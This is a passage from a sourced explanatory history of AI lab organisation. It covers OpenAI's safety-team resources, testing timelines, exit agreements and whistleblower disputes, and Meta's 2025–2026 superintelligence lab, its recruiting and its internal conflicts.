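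All these witnesses had interests that could have affected their testimony. Murati runs a competing AI company, Toner had lost her board seat, and Zilis works for one of Musk's companies and has four children with him. Musk's lawyers used the testimony to attack Altman's credibility, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). But Sutskever still held OpenAI shares worth about $7 billion, so criticizing Altman went against his financial interest. Altman denied being dishonest. Under cross-examination, he mostly asked Musk's lawyer to point him to specific testimony or said he was unaware of the accusations, according to Gold and Delouya's *There was a 'morale boost' when Elon Musk left OpenAI* (2026).

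The evidence fits a dispute over trust better than a dispute over how fast to build AI. In the testimony described here, no one identifies a model that the directors wanted to stop. But trust mattered to safety too, because the directors relied on Altman for much of what they knew about the company. CNA's *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* reports that Sutskever made a similar connection at the trial, saying that Altman's conduct was "not conducive to any grand goal", including the creation of safe AGI.

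### What the Superalignment team received

The Superalignment team also lost its most powerful advocate, Sutskever, as a result of the removal. He never returned to work at OpenAI after Altman came back, although he did not formally leave until May 2024. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) gives the fullest account of what followed, based on information from about six people familiar with the team.

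OpenAI set compute budgets every quarter, and researchers could request extra "flex" compute for new projects between reviews. According to Kahn's sources, the team's regular budget was far below 20% of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023, and OpenAI's leaders routinely rejected its flex requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, told the team about the refusals. Murati and others took part in the decisions.

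Five of the sources said access to compute got worse after the fight over Altman. Another said the team had been short of it from the beginning. Both accounts could be right. If the shortage did exist from the beginning, OpenAI's leaders were failing to provide enough compute even while Sutskever had influence and a board seat, so his departure would explain only part of the problem.

The sources spoke anonymously because they feared losing their jobs or their shares, and some may have wanted a bigger budget for their own work. But they all agreed that the team never got anything close to 20%, and Leike said publicly that it had struggled for compute. OpenAI did not answer Kahn's request for comment. It could have argued that it had not yet broken its commitment because it could still provide most of the compute in the fourth year, but that schedule would have been hard to reconcile with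 the urgency of the original announcement.

About 25 people may not have been able to make good use of a fifth of OpenAI's chips, since a new team needs time to design experiments large enough to use that many. This would justify a small regular budget at the start. It is a weaker reason to keep refusing requests for specific projects, and one source said that the shortage had held up the team's more ambitious ideas.

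The team did publish some research. In a December 2023 paper, its researchers trained GPT-4 on labels produced by a much weaker model, roughly at the level of GPT-2, to imitate a future in which humans supervise systems more capable than themselves. On language tasks, with a method that encouraged GPT-4 to rely on its own predictions, it performed close to the level of GPT-3.5. It outperformed its weak supervisor but fell short of its full ability. The result was encouraging, though language tasks with known answers are much easier to check than the behaviour of a superintelligent system.

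### Leike resigns and OpenAI dissolves the team

Sutskever and Leike left in mid-May 2024. Sutskever said in his farewell message that he was confident OpenAI would build safe and beneficial AGI. In his deposition, he explained that he had "a big new vision" that suited a new company better, and he soon co-founded Safe Superintelligence Inc.

Leike was much more critical. In a 17 May post quoted by BTW Media, he wrote that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's core priorities for some time, "until we finally reached a breaking point". He wrote that his team had been "sailing against the wind" over the previous months, and that safety culture had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Palazzolo, in *What Altman Will Do to Make OpenAI Live Up to Its Name*, picked out his complaints that the team had too few resources and that it had too little say over the company's work,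 a problem that more chips would not have fixed.

In the same posts, Leike urged his former colleagues to "act with the gravitas appropriate for what you're doing" (Goldman, 2024). He joined Anthropic later that month. This gave him an interest in OpenAI's reputation, but his account matches what Kahn's sources said about compute.

OpenAI told the remaining members that it was disbanding the team and moving them to other groups. Altman replied to Leike, agreeing that the company had a lot more to do. In a joint statement, Altman and Brockman wrote that OpenAI needed to keep improving its safety work "to match the stakes of each new model". They put more weight on testing models under development than on theories about controlling much more powerful ones.

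There is a reasonable case for folding the team into OpenAI's wider research arm. Researchers who work alongside the people training a model can influence it earlier and test their ideas on the newest systems, and OpenAI gave similar reasons for the change. Holmes, in *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, took the argument seriously but thought critics had good reason to doubt that the new structure would give safety enough priority. A separate team at least has its own budget and a leader who can complain when the company cuts it. Once its members are spread across other groups, outsiders can't easily tell how much of their time still goes to alignment. The change also moved effort away from the problem OpenAI had wanted to solve by 2027, since tests of current models show little about systems that people can no longer judge.

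More safety researchers left over the summer. Fortune (2024) listed eight who had gone by late August, including the co-founder John Schulman and Collin Burns, who had worked on the December paper. They did not all leave in protest. Schulman, who went to Anthropic to focus on alignment, said OpenAI's leaders had been very committed to investing in it. The reasons people gave for leaving are therefore a better guide to how the company treated its safety staff than the number who left.

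### Reports of shortened testing

Safety staff also complained that they had too little time. On 13 May 2024, the week Leike left, OpenAI launched GPT-4o, a model that could handle speech and images as well as text. In July the *Washington Post* reported that some members of the safety team had felt pressure to rush a new set of tests for catastrophic risks to meet the launch date. One person said the company had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe to release.

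OpenAI answered that it "didn't cut corners" but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams. A member of its preparedness team, which ran the tests, told the newspaper that staff had squeezed the tests into a single week. He said the tests had been sufficient, but that this was not the best way to work and the company was rethinking its approach. His account partly supports both sides, since OpenAI had completed the tests, but a bad result would have been hard to act on with the date already set and the celebration planned.

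In April 2025 the *Financial Times*, which spoke to eight people familiar with the testing, reported that OpenAI had cut the time for evaluating its newest models from months to days. One of them, who had tested GPT-4, said that testers had six months before its release in 2023 and discovered some dangerous capabilities only after two months. Some testers of the reasoning model o3 had less than a week.

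OpenAI said it had made its evaluations more efficient, partly through automation, and Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said it had a good balance between speed and thoroughness. This could well be true of tests with fixed questions, which a computer can run thousands of times in a night. Automation helps less when people are looking for an unexpected danger, because they have to try something, study the result and think of the next attempt. The GPT-4 tester's experience suggests that extra weeks can matter for this work.

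Former staff also objected that OpenAI sometimes tested an earlier version of a model than the one it released. OpenAI replied that the versions were "basically identical". If so, the test results should apply to both, but only OpenAI could compare them. Neither newspaper showed that OpenAI had released a model that longer testing would have stopped. The reports are good evidence that launch dates put testers under time pressure, but much weaker evidence of how this affected the public.

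### Exit agreements and the "Right to Warn" letter

Until May 2024, former OpenAI employees took a large financial risk if they described these conflicts. The company's exit agreements barred them from criticising it and from acknowledging that the ban existed. OpenAI could take back vested equity, meaning shares they had already earned, from anyone who broke the agreement or refused to sign it.

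Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left in April 2024 because he had lost trust in OpenAI's leaders, refused to sign. He said the equity he could lose was about 85% of his family's wealth. After the news site Vox reported the terms in May, Altman wrote that he was "genuinely embarrassed", that he had not known about the provision, and that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity. Vox then published company documents, signed by Altman, that contained such provisions. Even if he had not read every clause, he was responsible for a rule that helped keep criticism of his leadership private.

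The threat of losing vested equity could keep former employees quiet even if OpenAI never acted on it. The terms also make their earlier silence hard to interpret, since even those with complaints had a reason to say nothing. OpenAI soon told former employees that it would not take away their vested equity or enforce the non-disparagement terms, except where both sides had agreed not to disparage each other.

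On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter titled *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven were from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind. Six signed anonymously, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. The signatories argued that ordinary whistleblower laws offered too little protection because those laws focus on illegal activity, and many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated.

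The signatories asked companies to stop using agreements that forbid criticism about risks, to support a culture of open criticism, and to create an anonymous way to report concerns to the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation. Their most contentious request was that companies not punish staff who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed. Employees might misjudge what is safe to publish, and competitors could benefit from a leak. To address these concerns, the signatories accepted that companies could protect trade secrets, and sought protection for public disclosure only where no adequate internal channel existed.

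OpenAI said that it was proud of its safety record, that it agreed rigorous debate was crucial, and that it already had an anonymous hotline. The signatories also wanted regulators and outside experts to receive the reports, because a hotline run by the company is little help to an employee whose complaint is about the company's leaders.

### What changed afterwards

Staff who left OpenAI after May 2024 could criticise it with less fear of losing their shares. The company also changed who oversees releases. In May, its board set up the Safety and Security Committee with Altman, the chief executive, as a member. He left the committee in September, and OpenAI put it under Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, and gave it the power to delay a launch over safety concerns. This was an improvement because Altman no longer helped review his own decisions.

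In August 2024 Altman wrote that OpenAI was committed to giving at least 20% of its computing resources "to safety efforts across the entire company". He presented this as the promise OpenAI had made in July 2023, but that promise was for superintelligence alignment, which OpenAI had described as separate from its work on the safety of current models. Under the new wording, the company could count routine tests of a chatbot towards the total. It did not publish figures that would let anyone check the share.

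In October 2024 OpenAI also broke up its AGI Readiness team, which advised the company on how prepared it and the rest of the world were for AGI. Miles Brundage, the senior adviser who led it, left to do research with more independence and freedom to publish. He wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab was ready, and that he did not think the company's leaders would dispute this. OpenAI supported his decision and divided the team's work among other groups. As with Superalignment, the people and projects could continue, but OpenAI no longer had a team dedicated to the work.

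In 2025 two watchdog groups collected many of these complaints in a report, "The OpenAI Files", which Fortune (2025) covered. The report drew on legal documents, press coverage and insiders' accounts. Much of it therefore repeats earlier reporting and should not count as separate confirmation.

Staff can still lose their jobs after a dispute over information. In October 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Jasmine Wang and Tomek Korbak. According to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026), the company said an investigation had found clear violations of its rules on sensitive information. The researchers warned that the firings would make safety staff afraid to raise concerns. They published their letter to OpenAI's leaders the week after they were fired. Publishing it would have been much riskier under the exit terms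 of early 2024.

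## 2025: Meta's superintelligence lab and the contest for researchers

In early 2025, Meta's advertising business could pay for enormous data centres, but the company's models were falling behind those of OpenAI and Google. Mark Zuckerberg responded by reorganising Meta's AI staff several times in a few months and offering outside researchers unusually large sums to join.

### Llama 4 and the split of May 2025

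In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4, the latest in a family of language models that anyone could download and run. It "landed with a thud", according to Glover's *Meta Is Shaking Up Its AI Division Again* (2025). Meta had advertised a high rank on LMArena, a website where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers. But that rank belonged to an unreleased version tuned for conversation, and the public version ranked much lower. Meta also kept delaying Behemoth, the largest Llama 4 model, after disappointing tests.

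In late May, Chris Cox, Meta's chief product officer, split the company's generative AI staff into two teams, according to a memo from him reported in Axios' *Meta shuffles AI team to compete with OpenAI and Google*. One, an AI products team, took over the Meta AI assistant and the AI features in Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. The other, AGI Foundations, took over the Llama models and the work on reasoning, voice and multimedia. FAIR, the long-term AI research lab Meta founded in 2013, stayed separate from both, although one of its multimedia teams moved to AGI Foundations.

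Cox wanted the teams to work faster. He wrote that the new structure would give each group more ownership "while minimizing (but making explicit) team dependencies". A team that runs the assistant, for example, depends on another team if it can't launch a voice feature until that team finishes the voice model. Separating product work from model building protects model builders from urgent product requests, but it doesn't make them better at building models. Meta had already reorganized its AI teams in 2023 to speed them up, and by May 2025 it was losing researchers to competitors such as the French company Mistral.

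### The Scale AI deal and the founding of Meta Superintelligence Labs

Zuckerberg then treated the problem as a shortage of the right people. In June Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, which labels the data developers use to train models, and Scale's 28-year-old chief executive, Alexandr Wang, joined Meta as part of the deal (eWeek, *Meta's New Superintelligence Division*). The shares had no voting rights. Meta's revenue was $46.6 billion in the most recent quarter (Goldman 2025, *Meta wants to speed its race to 'superintelligence'*), so the stake cost roughly four weeks of revenue.

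For that money Meta got a leader, Wang, who knew the industry well because Scale had supplied OpenAI, Google and Microsoft as well as Meta. His first job was to help recruit a small group of very expensive researchers. He was also a risky choice. *Mark Zuckerberg overhauled Meta’s entire AI org in a risky, multibillion-dollar bet* (Goldman, 2025) noted that he was not a computer scientist but would lead many people who were. Zuckerberg told staff he considered Wang "the most impressive founder of his generation".

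Zuckerberg also tried to buy whole labs. Ilya Sutskever turned down an offer for Safe Superintelligence Inc., and Mira Murati rejected one for Thinking Machines Lab, the start-up she had founded after leaving OpenAI. Meta then tried to recruit their colleagues individually, and hired Daniel Gross, who had been running Safe Superintelligence.

On 30 June Zuckerberg announced Meta Superintelligence Labs (MSL). The division combined the product teams, AGI Foundations and FAIR with a new laboratory for Meta's next generation of models. Wang became Meta's first chief AI officer. Nat Friedman, a former chief executive of the code-hosting company GitHub, co-led the division with him and ran products and applied research. In his memo, Zuckerberg named 11 researchers who had joined from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

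Meta meant MSL to recruit the skill that Llama 4 had lacked and to bring together FAIR, the Llama teams and the product staff in one division. Cox had separated the Llama and product teams only about a month earlier. Zuckerberg told recruits that Meta could spend more on data centres than smaller laboratories could, which made it "uniquely positioned to deliver superintelligence to the world".

### The division into four groups

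In August Wang split MSL into four groups, according to Capital Brief's *Meta splits AI division into four new groups in latest restructuring*. He led TBD Lab, short for "to be determined", which was responsible for training Meta's largest models. Friedman led Products and Applied Research, and Aparna Ramani, a Meta vice president, ran a group that provided computing infrastructure. FAIR became the fourth group. Wang wrote in a memo that he wanted FAIR to be "an innovation engine for MSL" whose best ideas would go into TBD Lab's training runs, according to Field's *What’s really happening with the hires at Meta Superintelligence Labs*.

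This arrangement was supposed to clarify who trained the frontier model and who supplied the ideas, machines and products around it. Wang acknowledged that reorganisations disrupt work but expected this one to bring "more velocity over the long term". Meta dissolved AGI Foundations after about three months and sent its staff to other parts of MSL. Glover noticed that Wang's memo did not list TBD Lab among their destinations. Many of the people who had built Llama 4 therefore had no obvious way to join the group building its successor. The New York Times reported that Meta was giving up on Behemoth.

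Under the August memo, Friedman, who had initially led MSL with Wang, now reported to him. So did Yann LeCun, FAIR's chief scientist and one of the best-known researchers in the field. LeCun left that autumn.

In Wang's description, none of the four groups had safety as its main task. His plan for reaching superintelligence had a group for training models, one for machines and one for products, but no comparable group for controlling the resulting systems. He put an existing team called Trust in the Products and Applied Research group, along with the teams for the assistant, voice and media. People elsewhere at Meta may still have worked on dangerous capabilities.

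The Information counted the August division as Meta's fourth AI restructuring in six months. The others were the May split, the founding of MSL and, probably, the Scale AI deal, which put a newcomer in charge. The changes came too fast for anyone to learn much from them. Training and testing a large model takes months, so Meta replaced AGI Foundations before the unit could have shown whether it worked.

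Outside analysts disagreed about how much this mattered. Mike Proulx of the research firm Forrester told Goldman that constant upheaval was normal in such a fast-moving field. Cat Valverde, who runs an AI consultancy, thought that adding recruits to an organisation with changing reporting lines would "compound the mess". She saw Meta's August hiring freeze as a sensible attempt to find out whether the new structure worked. Meta called the freeze a temporary pause for budget planning, with exceptions for critical jobs. That description seems fair, since Meta resumed hiring.

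### How TBD Lab was supposed to work

TBD Lab had about 50 members in a division of around 3,000. Zuckerberg described its structure as "very flat" and compared its work to "a group science project" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *Mark Zuckerberg says this Superintelligence Labs team has a flat leadership structure*). He also compared the lab to a boat in which everyone has to pull their weight, saying that one weak member does far more damage there than in most of the company.

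Keeping such a group small makes good technical sense. Decisions about data, model design and training affect one another, and a mistake in one can waste weeks of work on thousands of chips. Fifty people can keep track of each other's changes much more easily than 500. A small group can also keep its methods secret more easily, which matters when competitors are trying to hire its members.

Zuckerberg said he set no deadlines because researchers can't know how long a discovery will take and already want to be at the frontier. "Me setting a deadline for them isn't going to help," he said. But he was closely involved in the lab's hiring and operations, and Bloomberg had reported in June that he rearranged desks at Meta's headquarters so the new team would sit near him. Researchers who work that close to the chief executive can sense his impatience without a written deadline.

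The Financial Times reported that Zuckerberg was pressing Wang to move faster. Meta dismissed this as "manufactured tension without basis in fact", according to The Decoder's *Meta's superintelligence hires left for OpenAI after only a few weeks* (2025). Both accounts could be partly true, since a chief executive can refuse to set a deadline and still keep pressing for faster work.

The seating plan and flat structure also gave TBD Lab direct access to the chief executive, which helps a group win chips and staff. This could affect safety, because having few managers between the researchers and the chief executive speeds up decisions but leaves fewer people in a position to object.

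### The pay offers

By mid-August 2025 Meta had recruited more than 50 AI researchers and engineers, according to Wall Street Journal figures cited by Glover. More than 20 came from OpenAI, at least 13 from Google, three each from Apple and xAI, and two from Anthropic. Newspapers reported pay that had little precedent for employees who were not running a company.

The New York Times reported that Matt Deitke, a 24-year-old who had left a doctoral programme and co-founded a small AI company, turned down an offer of about $125 million from Meta. Zuckerberg then met him and doubled the offer to roughly $250 million over four years, and Deitke accepted.

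The largest reported offer was to Andrew Tulloch, a co-founder of Thinking Machines Lab who had earlier spent 11 years at Meta. The Wall Street Journal wrote that the package could have reached $1.5 billion over six years if he received every bonus and the stock did well. Andy Stone, a Meta spokesman, called this "inaccurate and ridiculous", according to TNW's *Andrew Tulloch, Meta’s star AI recruit, is leaving*. Tulloch refused at first but joined Meta some months later on undisclosed terms.

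Meta also disputed reports of packages worth up to $300 million over four years. It has not published its own figures, so it is unclear whether the reports were far off or only somewhat too high. Sam Altman claimed that Meta had offered OpenAI's staff signing bonuses of up to $100 million (NDTV Profit's *Joshua Gross Rejoins Meta From Thinking Machines Lab*). Lucas Beyer, one of the researchers who left OpenAI for Meta that June, publicly denied receiving such a bonus. Altman stood to benefit from a high number, because a researcher who has heard of $100 million may find a real offer of $20 million disappointing.

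Recruits don't receive the full reported value of their pay packages up front. Most of the money usually comes as stock that the company hands over in stages, and people who leave early lose whatever they haven't yet received. If a $250 million package paid out evenly over four years, someone who left after one year would keep $62.5 million.

Such offers can make commercial sense given the cost of computing. Meta expected to spend up to $72 billion on data centres and other capital projects in 2025. If $40 billion of this went on training and running AI models, a researcher's idea that produced the same results with 1% less computing power would save $400 million, more than Deitke's reported pay for four years. But nobody can reliably predict which researcher will have such an idea, and a company that pays 50 people on this basis is relying on many of them to have one.

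AI staff told Field that some researchers had turned down offers from Meta, particularly to join TBD Lab, because they could already earn a great deal elsewhere and preferred an employer that shared their values. Those values ranged from AI safety to building AI as fast as possible.

### Who left, and what the departures show

Reports of departures began within weeks. Ethan Knight left TBD Lab after less than a month and returned to OpenAI. Avi Verma also returned to OpenAI, and Rishabh Agarwal, who had joined Meta from Google DeepMind in April, left to "take on a different kind of risk". Meta said that Verma and Agarwal had never started work in TBD Lab itself. This distinction matters in judging how well the lab kept its members, because it reduces the known losses from three to one, though The Decoder called it hair-splitting.

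Business Insider found that at least eight people across all of Meta Superintelligence Labs had left in under two months, according to TipRanks. Most of the eight were veterans who had worked on Meta's core AI infrastructure. A spokesperson replied that "some attrition is normal for any organization of this size".

The numbers support Meta's position. If 10% of the staff left in an ordinary year, a division of 3,000 would lose about 50 people in two months. Business Insider found far fewer, eight, although it counted only the people it could identify. TBD Lab lost one of its roughly 50 members in two months, a pace that would amount to six departures a year, or 12%. But one departure is too few to give a reliable rate, since a second would have doubled it.

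Outsiders cannot judge whether Meta was unusually bad at keeping researchers, because neither Meta nor competing labs publish how many people they hired or how long each one stayed. Reporters also hear about famous people first, so lists of departures mostly contain stars whom many employers want.

A count of departures also misses people who nearly left. The Financial Times, citing four people familiar with the matter, reported that Shengjia Zhao, one of the creators of ChatGPT, had threatened to return to OpenAI and had signed paperwork to do so. Meta then gave him the title of chief scientist. Stone replied that Zhao had been a co-founder and scientific leader of MSL from the start, which may be true but does not contradict the report that he almost left.

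Later departures were harder to attribute to early confusion. In July 2025, Ruoming Pang, Apple's top executive for AI models, agreed to join Meta, as Gurman reported in *Apple loses its top AI models executive to Meta’s hiring spree* (2025). The Information listed him among the expected leads of TBD Lab. He left Meta after about seven months, reportedly for OpenAI.

Tulloch stayed for less than a year. *AI researcher Andrew Tulloch is leaving Meta* (Albergotti, 2026) reported on 9 September, citing one person briefed on the matter, that he had put off leaving until Meta launched its assistant, Muse. The Wall Street Journal then reported that he was going to Anthropic, though neither Meta nor Anthropic had confirmed this at the time. If his package resembled the one that Meta disputes and paid out evenly, he gave up more than five-sixths of it. His departure is fairly good evidence that a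 huge package spread over years doesn't always keep someone, but it doesn't show that he was unhappy with TBD Lab, because no outlet reported why he left.

Meta was also still gaining researchers. Luke Metz joined MSL two weeks before the news about Tulloch. He had returned to OpenAI earlier in the year after a period at Thinking Machines Lab, according to *Meta hires OpenAI veteran Luke Metz* (Fried, 2026). xAI was losing prominent people too. Six of its 12 founders had left by February 2026, five of them within a year, Fortune (2026) reported. Founders and recruits have different reasons to stay, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that movement between laboratories had become common across the industry.

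### How competitors responded

OpenAI lost more people to Meta than any other company did. In June 2025 its chief research officer, Mark Chen, wrote to staff that it felt as if someone had broken into their home and stolen something. He said OpenAI was "recalibrating" pay and looking for creative ways to reward its best people. WIRED, which obtained the message, reported that many staff had been working up to 80 hours a week and that OpenAI was about to give most of them a week off. Another OpenAI leader warned staff that Meta would use the break to pressure them to decide quickly and alone.

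According to The Verge, OpenAI told about 1,000 research and engineering staff in August 2025 that they would receive special bonuses, some worth millions of dollars. OpenAI planned to pay the bonuses in instalments over two years, so anyone who left early would lose part of the money. In December the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dropped its rule that new employees must stay six months before receiving any stock. This made joining OpenAI less risky, but it also meant that new employees would lose less money if they left soon afterwards.

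Google hired in a similar way. A few weeks after the Scale AI deal, it agreed to pay $2.4 billion to license technology from Windsurf, a start-up that made coding tools, and Windsurf's chief executive and some of his colleagues moved to Google DeepMind.

In Britain, Google DeepMind could also use contracts to keep people away from competitors. Business Insider reported in April 2025 that some DeepMind staff there had agreed not to work for a competitor for six months after leaving, or up to a year for senior researchers. Google kept paying them during this time, but a year is very long in a field where methods change every few months. California does not enforce most such agreements, so Google could not hold its American staff in the same way. The terms may also matter for safety, because a researcher who objects to a DeepMind decision can resign but can't immediately do the same work at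 Anthropic.

Executives also asked for longer hours. In February 2025 Sergey Brin, one of Google's founders, wrote to staff working on Gemini that "60 hours a week is the sweet spot of productivity", according to the New York Times. He recommended being in the office at least every weekday and said the final race to AGI was under way. His memo was not company policy, but few employees would ignore such advice from a founder. Elon Musk set an example at xAI, posting in June 2025 that he was working through the night with the team on its next model.

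Meta's recruitment cannot have caused all of this, because Brin's memo and the report on DeepMind's contracts both came out before Zuckerberg started making offers. Competition for researchers was already intense, and Meta's money made it much more expensive. The clearest direct effects are at OpenAI, where Chen explicitly connected the change in pay to the people Meta had hired away.

### Research on stars who change employers

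Zuckerberg's plan assumed that researchers who had done excellent work at OpenAI or Google would do it again at Meta. Boris Groysberg, a professor at Harvard Business School, tested a similar assumption on Wall Street. He and several colleagues followed 1,052 star stock analysts who worked for 78 American investment banks between 1988 and 1996. Their measure was the annual ranking in the magazine *Institutional Investor*, for which professional investors vote for the best analysts in each industry.

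Groysberg, Ashish Nanda and Nitin Nohria summarised the results in the *Harvard Business Review* in 2004. In the year after changing banks, 46% of the stars did poorly. Performance fell by about 20% on average and had not recovered five years later. They suggested that this happened because much of an analyst's success comes from the bank, including its information, sales staff and the colleagues the analyst has learned to work with.

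In a 2008 paper in *Management Science*, Groysberg, Linda-Eling Lee and Nanda found no significant fall in performance among analysts who moved to a bank with better capabilities or brought teammates with them. Analysts who moved between equally capable banks did worse for two years, and those who went alone or to a weaker bank declined most. In other work, Groysberg found that women in the sample maintained their performance better than men after moving, apparently because they relied more on clients and contacts outside the bank.

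There are two reasons to be careful with the 20%. Investors' votes measure reputation as well as skill, so an analyst who changes banks may lose votes because fewer clients see her reports. Banks also tend to hire people after an exceptionally good year, and the next year is likely to be worse wherever they work. Comparing the movers with stars who stayed reduces this second problem but can't eliminate it, because the two groups may differ in other ways.

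Like the analysts, AI researchers depend on their employer's resources and their colleagues. A person who trained a model at OpenAI relied on its code, its data and colleagues who knew which shortcuts had failed. Meta had weaker models than OpenAI in mid-2025, so many of the recruits were making the kind of move that hurt analysts most, to a less capable employer. Daniel Newman of the research firm Futurum expected the new team to need "a period of acclimation", which fits Groysberg's findings.

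But Meta also did some of what had protected the analysts, by hiring groups of people who had worked together at OpenAI and giving them more computing power than most laboratories could offer. A researcher who knows how to make a training run stable can also pass that knowledge on to colleagues at Meta within weeks, whereas an analyst's judgement about one industry is harder to share. Meta could therefore gain from hiring a star whose own output fell by 20%, as long as the rest of the lab learned enough from her.

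Groysberg's work may apply better to TBD Lab as a team. In *Organization Science* in 2011, he, Jeffrey Polzer and Hillary Anger Elfenbein studied Wall Street research departments and found that adding stars improved a department's results up to a point, after which more stars made them slightly worse. The pattern was stronger when the stars covered the same few fields. TBD Lab was almost entirely stars, and nearly all of them specialised in large models. In *As Meta recruits AI superstars, classic pitfall awaits* (Constantz, 2025), Groysberg said the usual result of such expensive teams was "a lot of jealousy, backstabbing, sabotage". That is a much stronger claim than the modest decline in performance he found in the 2011 study.

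His figures also provide a rough standard for retention. On Wall Street, 36% of the stars left the bank that had hired them within three years, and another 29% left in the next two. If TBD Lab's 50 members left at the same rate, about 18 would be gone by the summer of 2028. By this standard, losing Knight, Pang and Tulloch in a little over a year was not surprising, although this counts only departures that made the news.

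No public ranking shows whether AI researchers did better or worse after joining Meta, and a model is the work of a whole team. TBD Lab's first model, Muse Spark, came out in April 2026 and reached the top five in an index by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. It was a clear improvement on Llama 4, which counts against the idea that the star team had simply failed. Meta had also given the team much more computing power, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from the new hires.

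## Autumn 2025 to autumn 2026: TBD Lab and the rest of Meta

Mark Zuckerberg seated TBD Lab, the small group that trains Meta's largest models, in a closed space beside his office. He wanted to keep it away from the company's bureaucracy, as Tan reported in *Meta’s new AI superstars are chafing against the rest of the company* (New York Times, December 2025). But the lab still needed data, chips and engineers from the rest of Meta, and over the following year it clashed with other parts of the company over all three.

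### Better models or better advertising

According to Slashdot's (2025) summary of Tan's article, Alexandr Wang, who runs the lab, privately told people in meetings that autumn that he disagreed with Chris Cox, Meta's chief product officer, and Andrew Bosworth, its chief technology officer. Cox and Bosworth wanted Wang's team to train its new model on Instagram and Facebook data so that Meta could use the model to improve feeds and advertising. Wang wanted to catch up with OpenAI and Google before turning to products.

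Cox and Bosworth had a strong commercial case. Advertising brings in nearly 98% of Meta's revenue, according to The Straits Times' *Fear and anger brew inside Meta amid AI frenzy* (2026). Gergely, in *The Pulse*, put that revenue at $228 billion a year, so a model that raised advertising sales by 1% would add more than $2 billion a year. Meta also has data on what billions of people watch and like, which competing laboratories can't easily get.

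Wang's position makes technical sense. Data about what people watch can help a model predict which video they will choose next, but it does little to improve skills such as writing software or working through proofs, where Meta was behind. A big training run also ties up thousands of chips for weeks, so a run designed for advertising would have delayed the attempt to catch up. A stronger general model could still improve the feeds later.

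Both sides were also resentful. Researchers at TBD Lab thought many Meta executives cared only about social media, while the lab's ambition, in the article's words, was "godlike A.I. superintelligence". *Zuckerberg’s AI hires disrupt Meta with swift exits and threats to leave*, a 2025 Financial Times report, described how Cox had lost control of generative AI to Wang because of Wang's direct line to Zuckerberg. Meta replied that Cox "remains heavily involved" in its AI work, including the recommendation systems that choose what people see. If so, Cox was asking for help with his own systems from a group he no longer controlled.

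The disagreement continued into 2026. In June, the Financial Times article *Inside Alexandr Wang’s bid to revive Meta’s AI edge* reported, citing people familiar with leadership discussions, that Wang put better models first while some other leaders cared more about releasing AI products quickly. One insider said Wang used staff presentations called "Vibe Checks" to talk about AI smart enough to solve the world's problems, while others focused on social media applications.

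Bosworth told Kantrowitz (2026), in *Meta’s Path To AI Relevance, According To Meta CTO Andrew Bosworth*, that having a state-of-the-art model was "super important" but that "the model itself isn't the value". He expected consumers to stop caring which model they were using. Meta already rents models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI for some of its development work, and Bosworth said that having a competitive model of its own limits how much they can charge. A model could do that without being the best in the world, but Wang wanted Meta to lead.

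Bosworth also praised Wang, and an executive has good reason to play down a feud in an interview. Still, his comments support the main point of the anonymous accounts, that Meta's leaders disagreed about how much depended on the model itself.

Both sides got part of what they wanted. TBD Lab made Muse Spark a general-purpose model, and Meta used it mainly in its own products. Wang had also argued for more emphasis on proprietary models, and Meta, which had released its Llama models openly, did not do the same with Muse Spark. But according to Infobae's *Quién es Alexandr Wang, el joven prodigio de IA en Meta* (2026), in October he announced a partnership to run Meta's open-weight models, which anyone can download, on Apple's Mac computers.

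### The budget and the October layoffs

The New York Times also reported that Meta had asked Bosworth to cut $2 billion from the proposed 2026 budget of Reality Labs, its headset and smart glasses division, to pay for Wang's team. Meta disputed this. There may have been a cut even if the reported purpose was wrong, because a company can shrink one division and expand another in the same budget round without moving money directly between them.

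Either way, $2 billion would have mattered more to Reality Labs than to Meta's AI effort. *A 44-minute call and a memo* (Witman, 2026) reports that Meta expected capital spending of $130 billion to $145 billion in 2026, up from $72.2 billion in 2025. The disputed sum is about 1.5% of the 2026 figure. It would also have come from the division developing the glasses that Zuckerberg wants his AI assistant to run on.

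The scale of the spending put Wang under pressure too. He recalled that Susan Li, Meta's chief financial officer, took him aside several times at an executive gathering in Hawaii at the end of 2025 and told him that the model had to work and that the result would be "very, very bad in financial terms" if it didn't. Infobae, citing the Financial Times, reported that Wang's progress report to executives late that year contained hardly any detail. With so little information, other executives could reasonably want some return from AI before the next model was ready.

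By then Meta had already cut jobs in Meta Superintelligence Labs, the division that includes TBD Lab. Axios reported in October 2025 that the company was eliminating about 600 jobs, between a sixth and a fifth of the division. The cuts affected FAIR, the older research laboratory, and the product and infrastructure groups, but not TBD Lab, which continued to hire.

Wang told staff that with fewer people, decisions would take fewer conversations. He already held this view before he joined Meta. Zuckerberg recalled that the first principle in a memo Wang sent him in April 2025 was that "you don't need a lot of people" and that the concentration of talent matters most. But the people who lost their jobs had seen Meta offer newcomers enormous sums months earlier, and the exemption for TBD Lab showed that Wang valued its work most.

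### LeCun leaves

Yann LeCun, who had led Meta's AI research since 2013, left at the end of 2025 to start his own company. In his last months he reported to Wang, who is more than 35 years younger. According to The Straits Times, LeCun told the Financial Times that Wang "learns fast" but has "no experience with research" and was pursuing "a dead end".

His criticism of Wang's experience was largely fair, since Wang had never worked on training models before he came to Meta. How much this matters is less clear, because Wang's job also involves recruiting researchers, choosing between their proposals and getting them chips. Russ Salakhutdinov, a Carnegie Mellon professor and former Meta vice-president of AI research, told the Financial Times that Wang "knows what he doesn't know and he's willing to listen".

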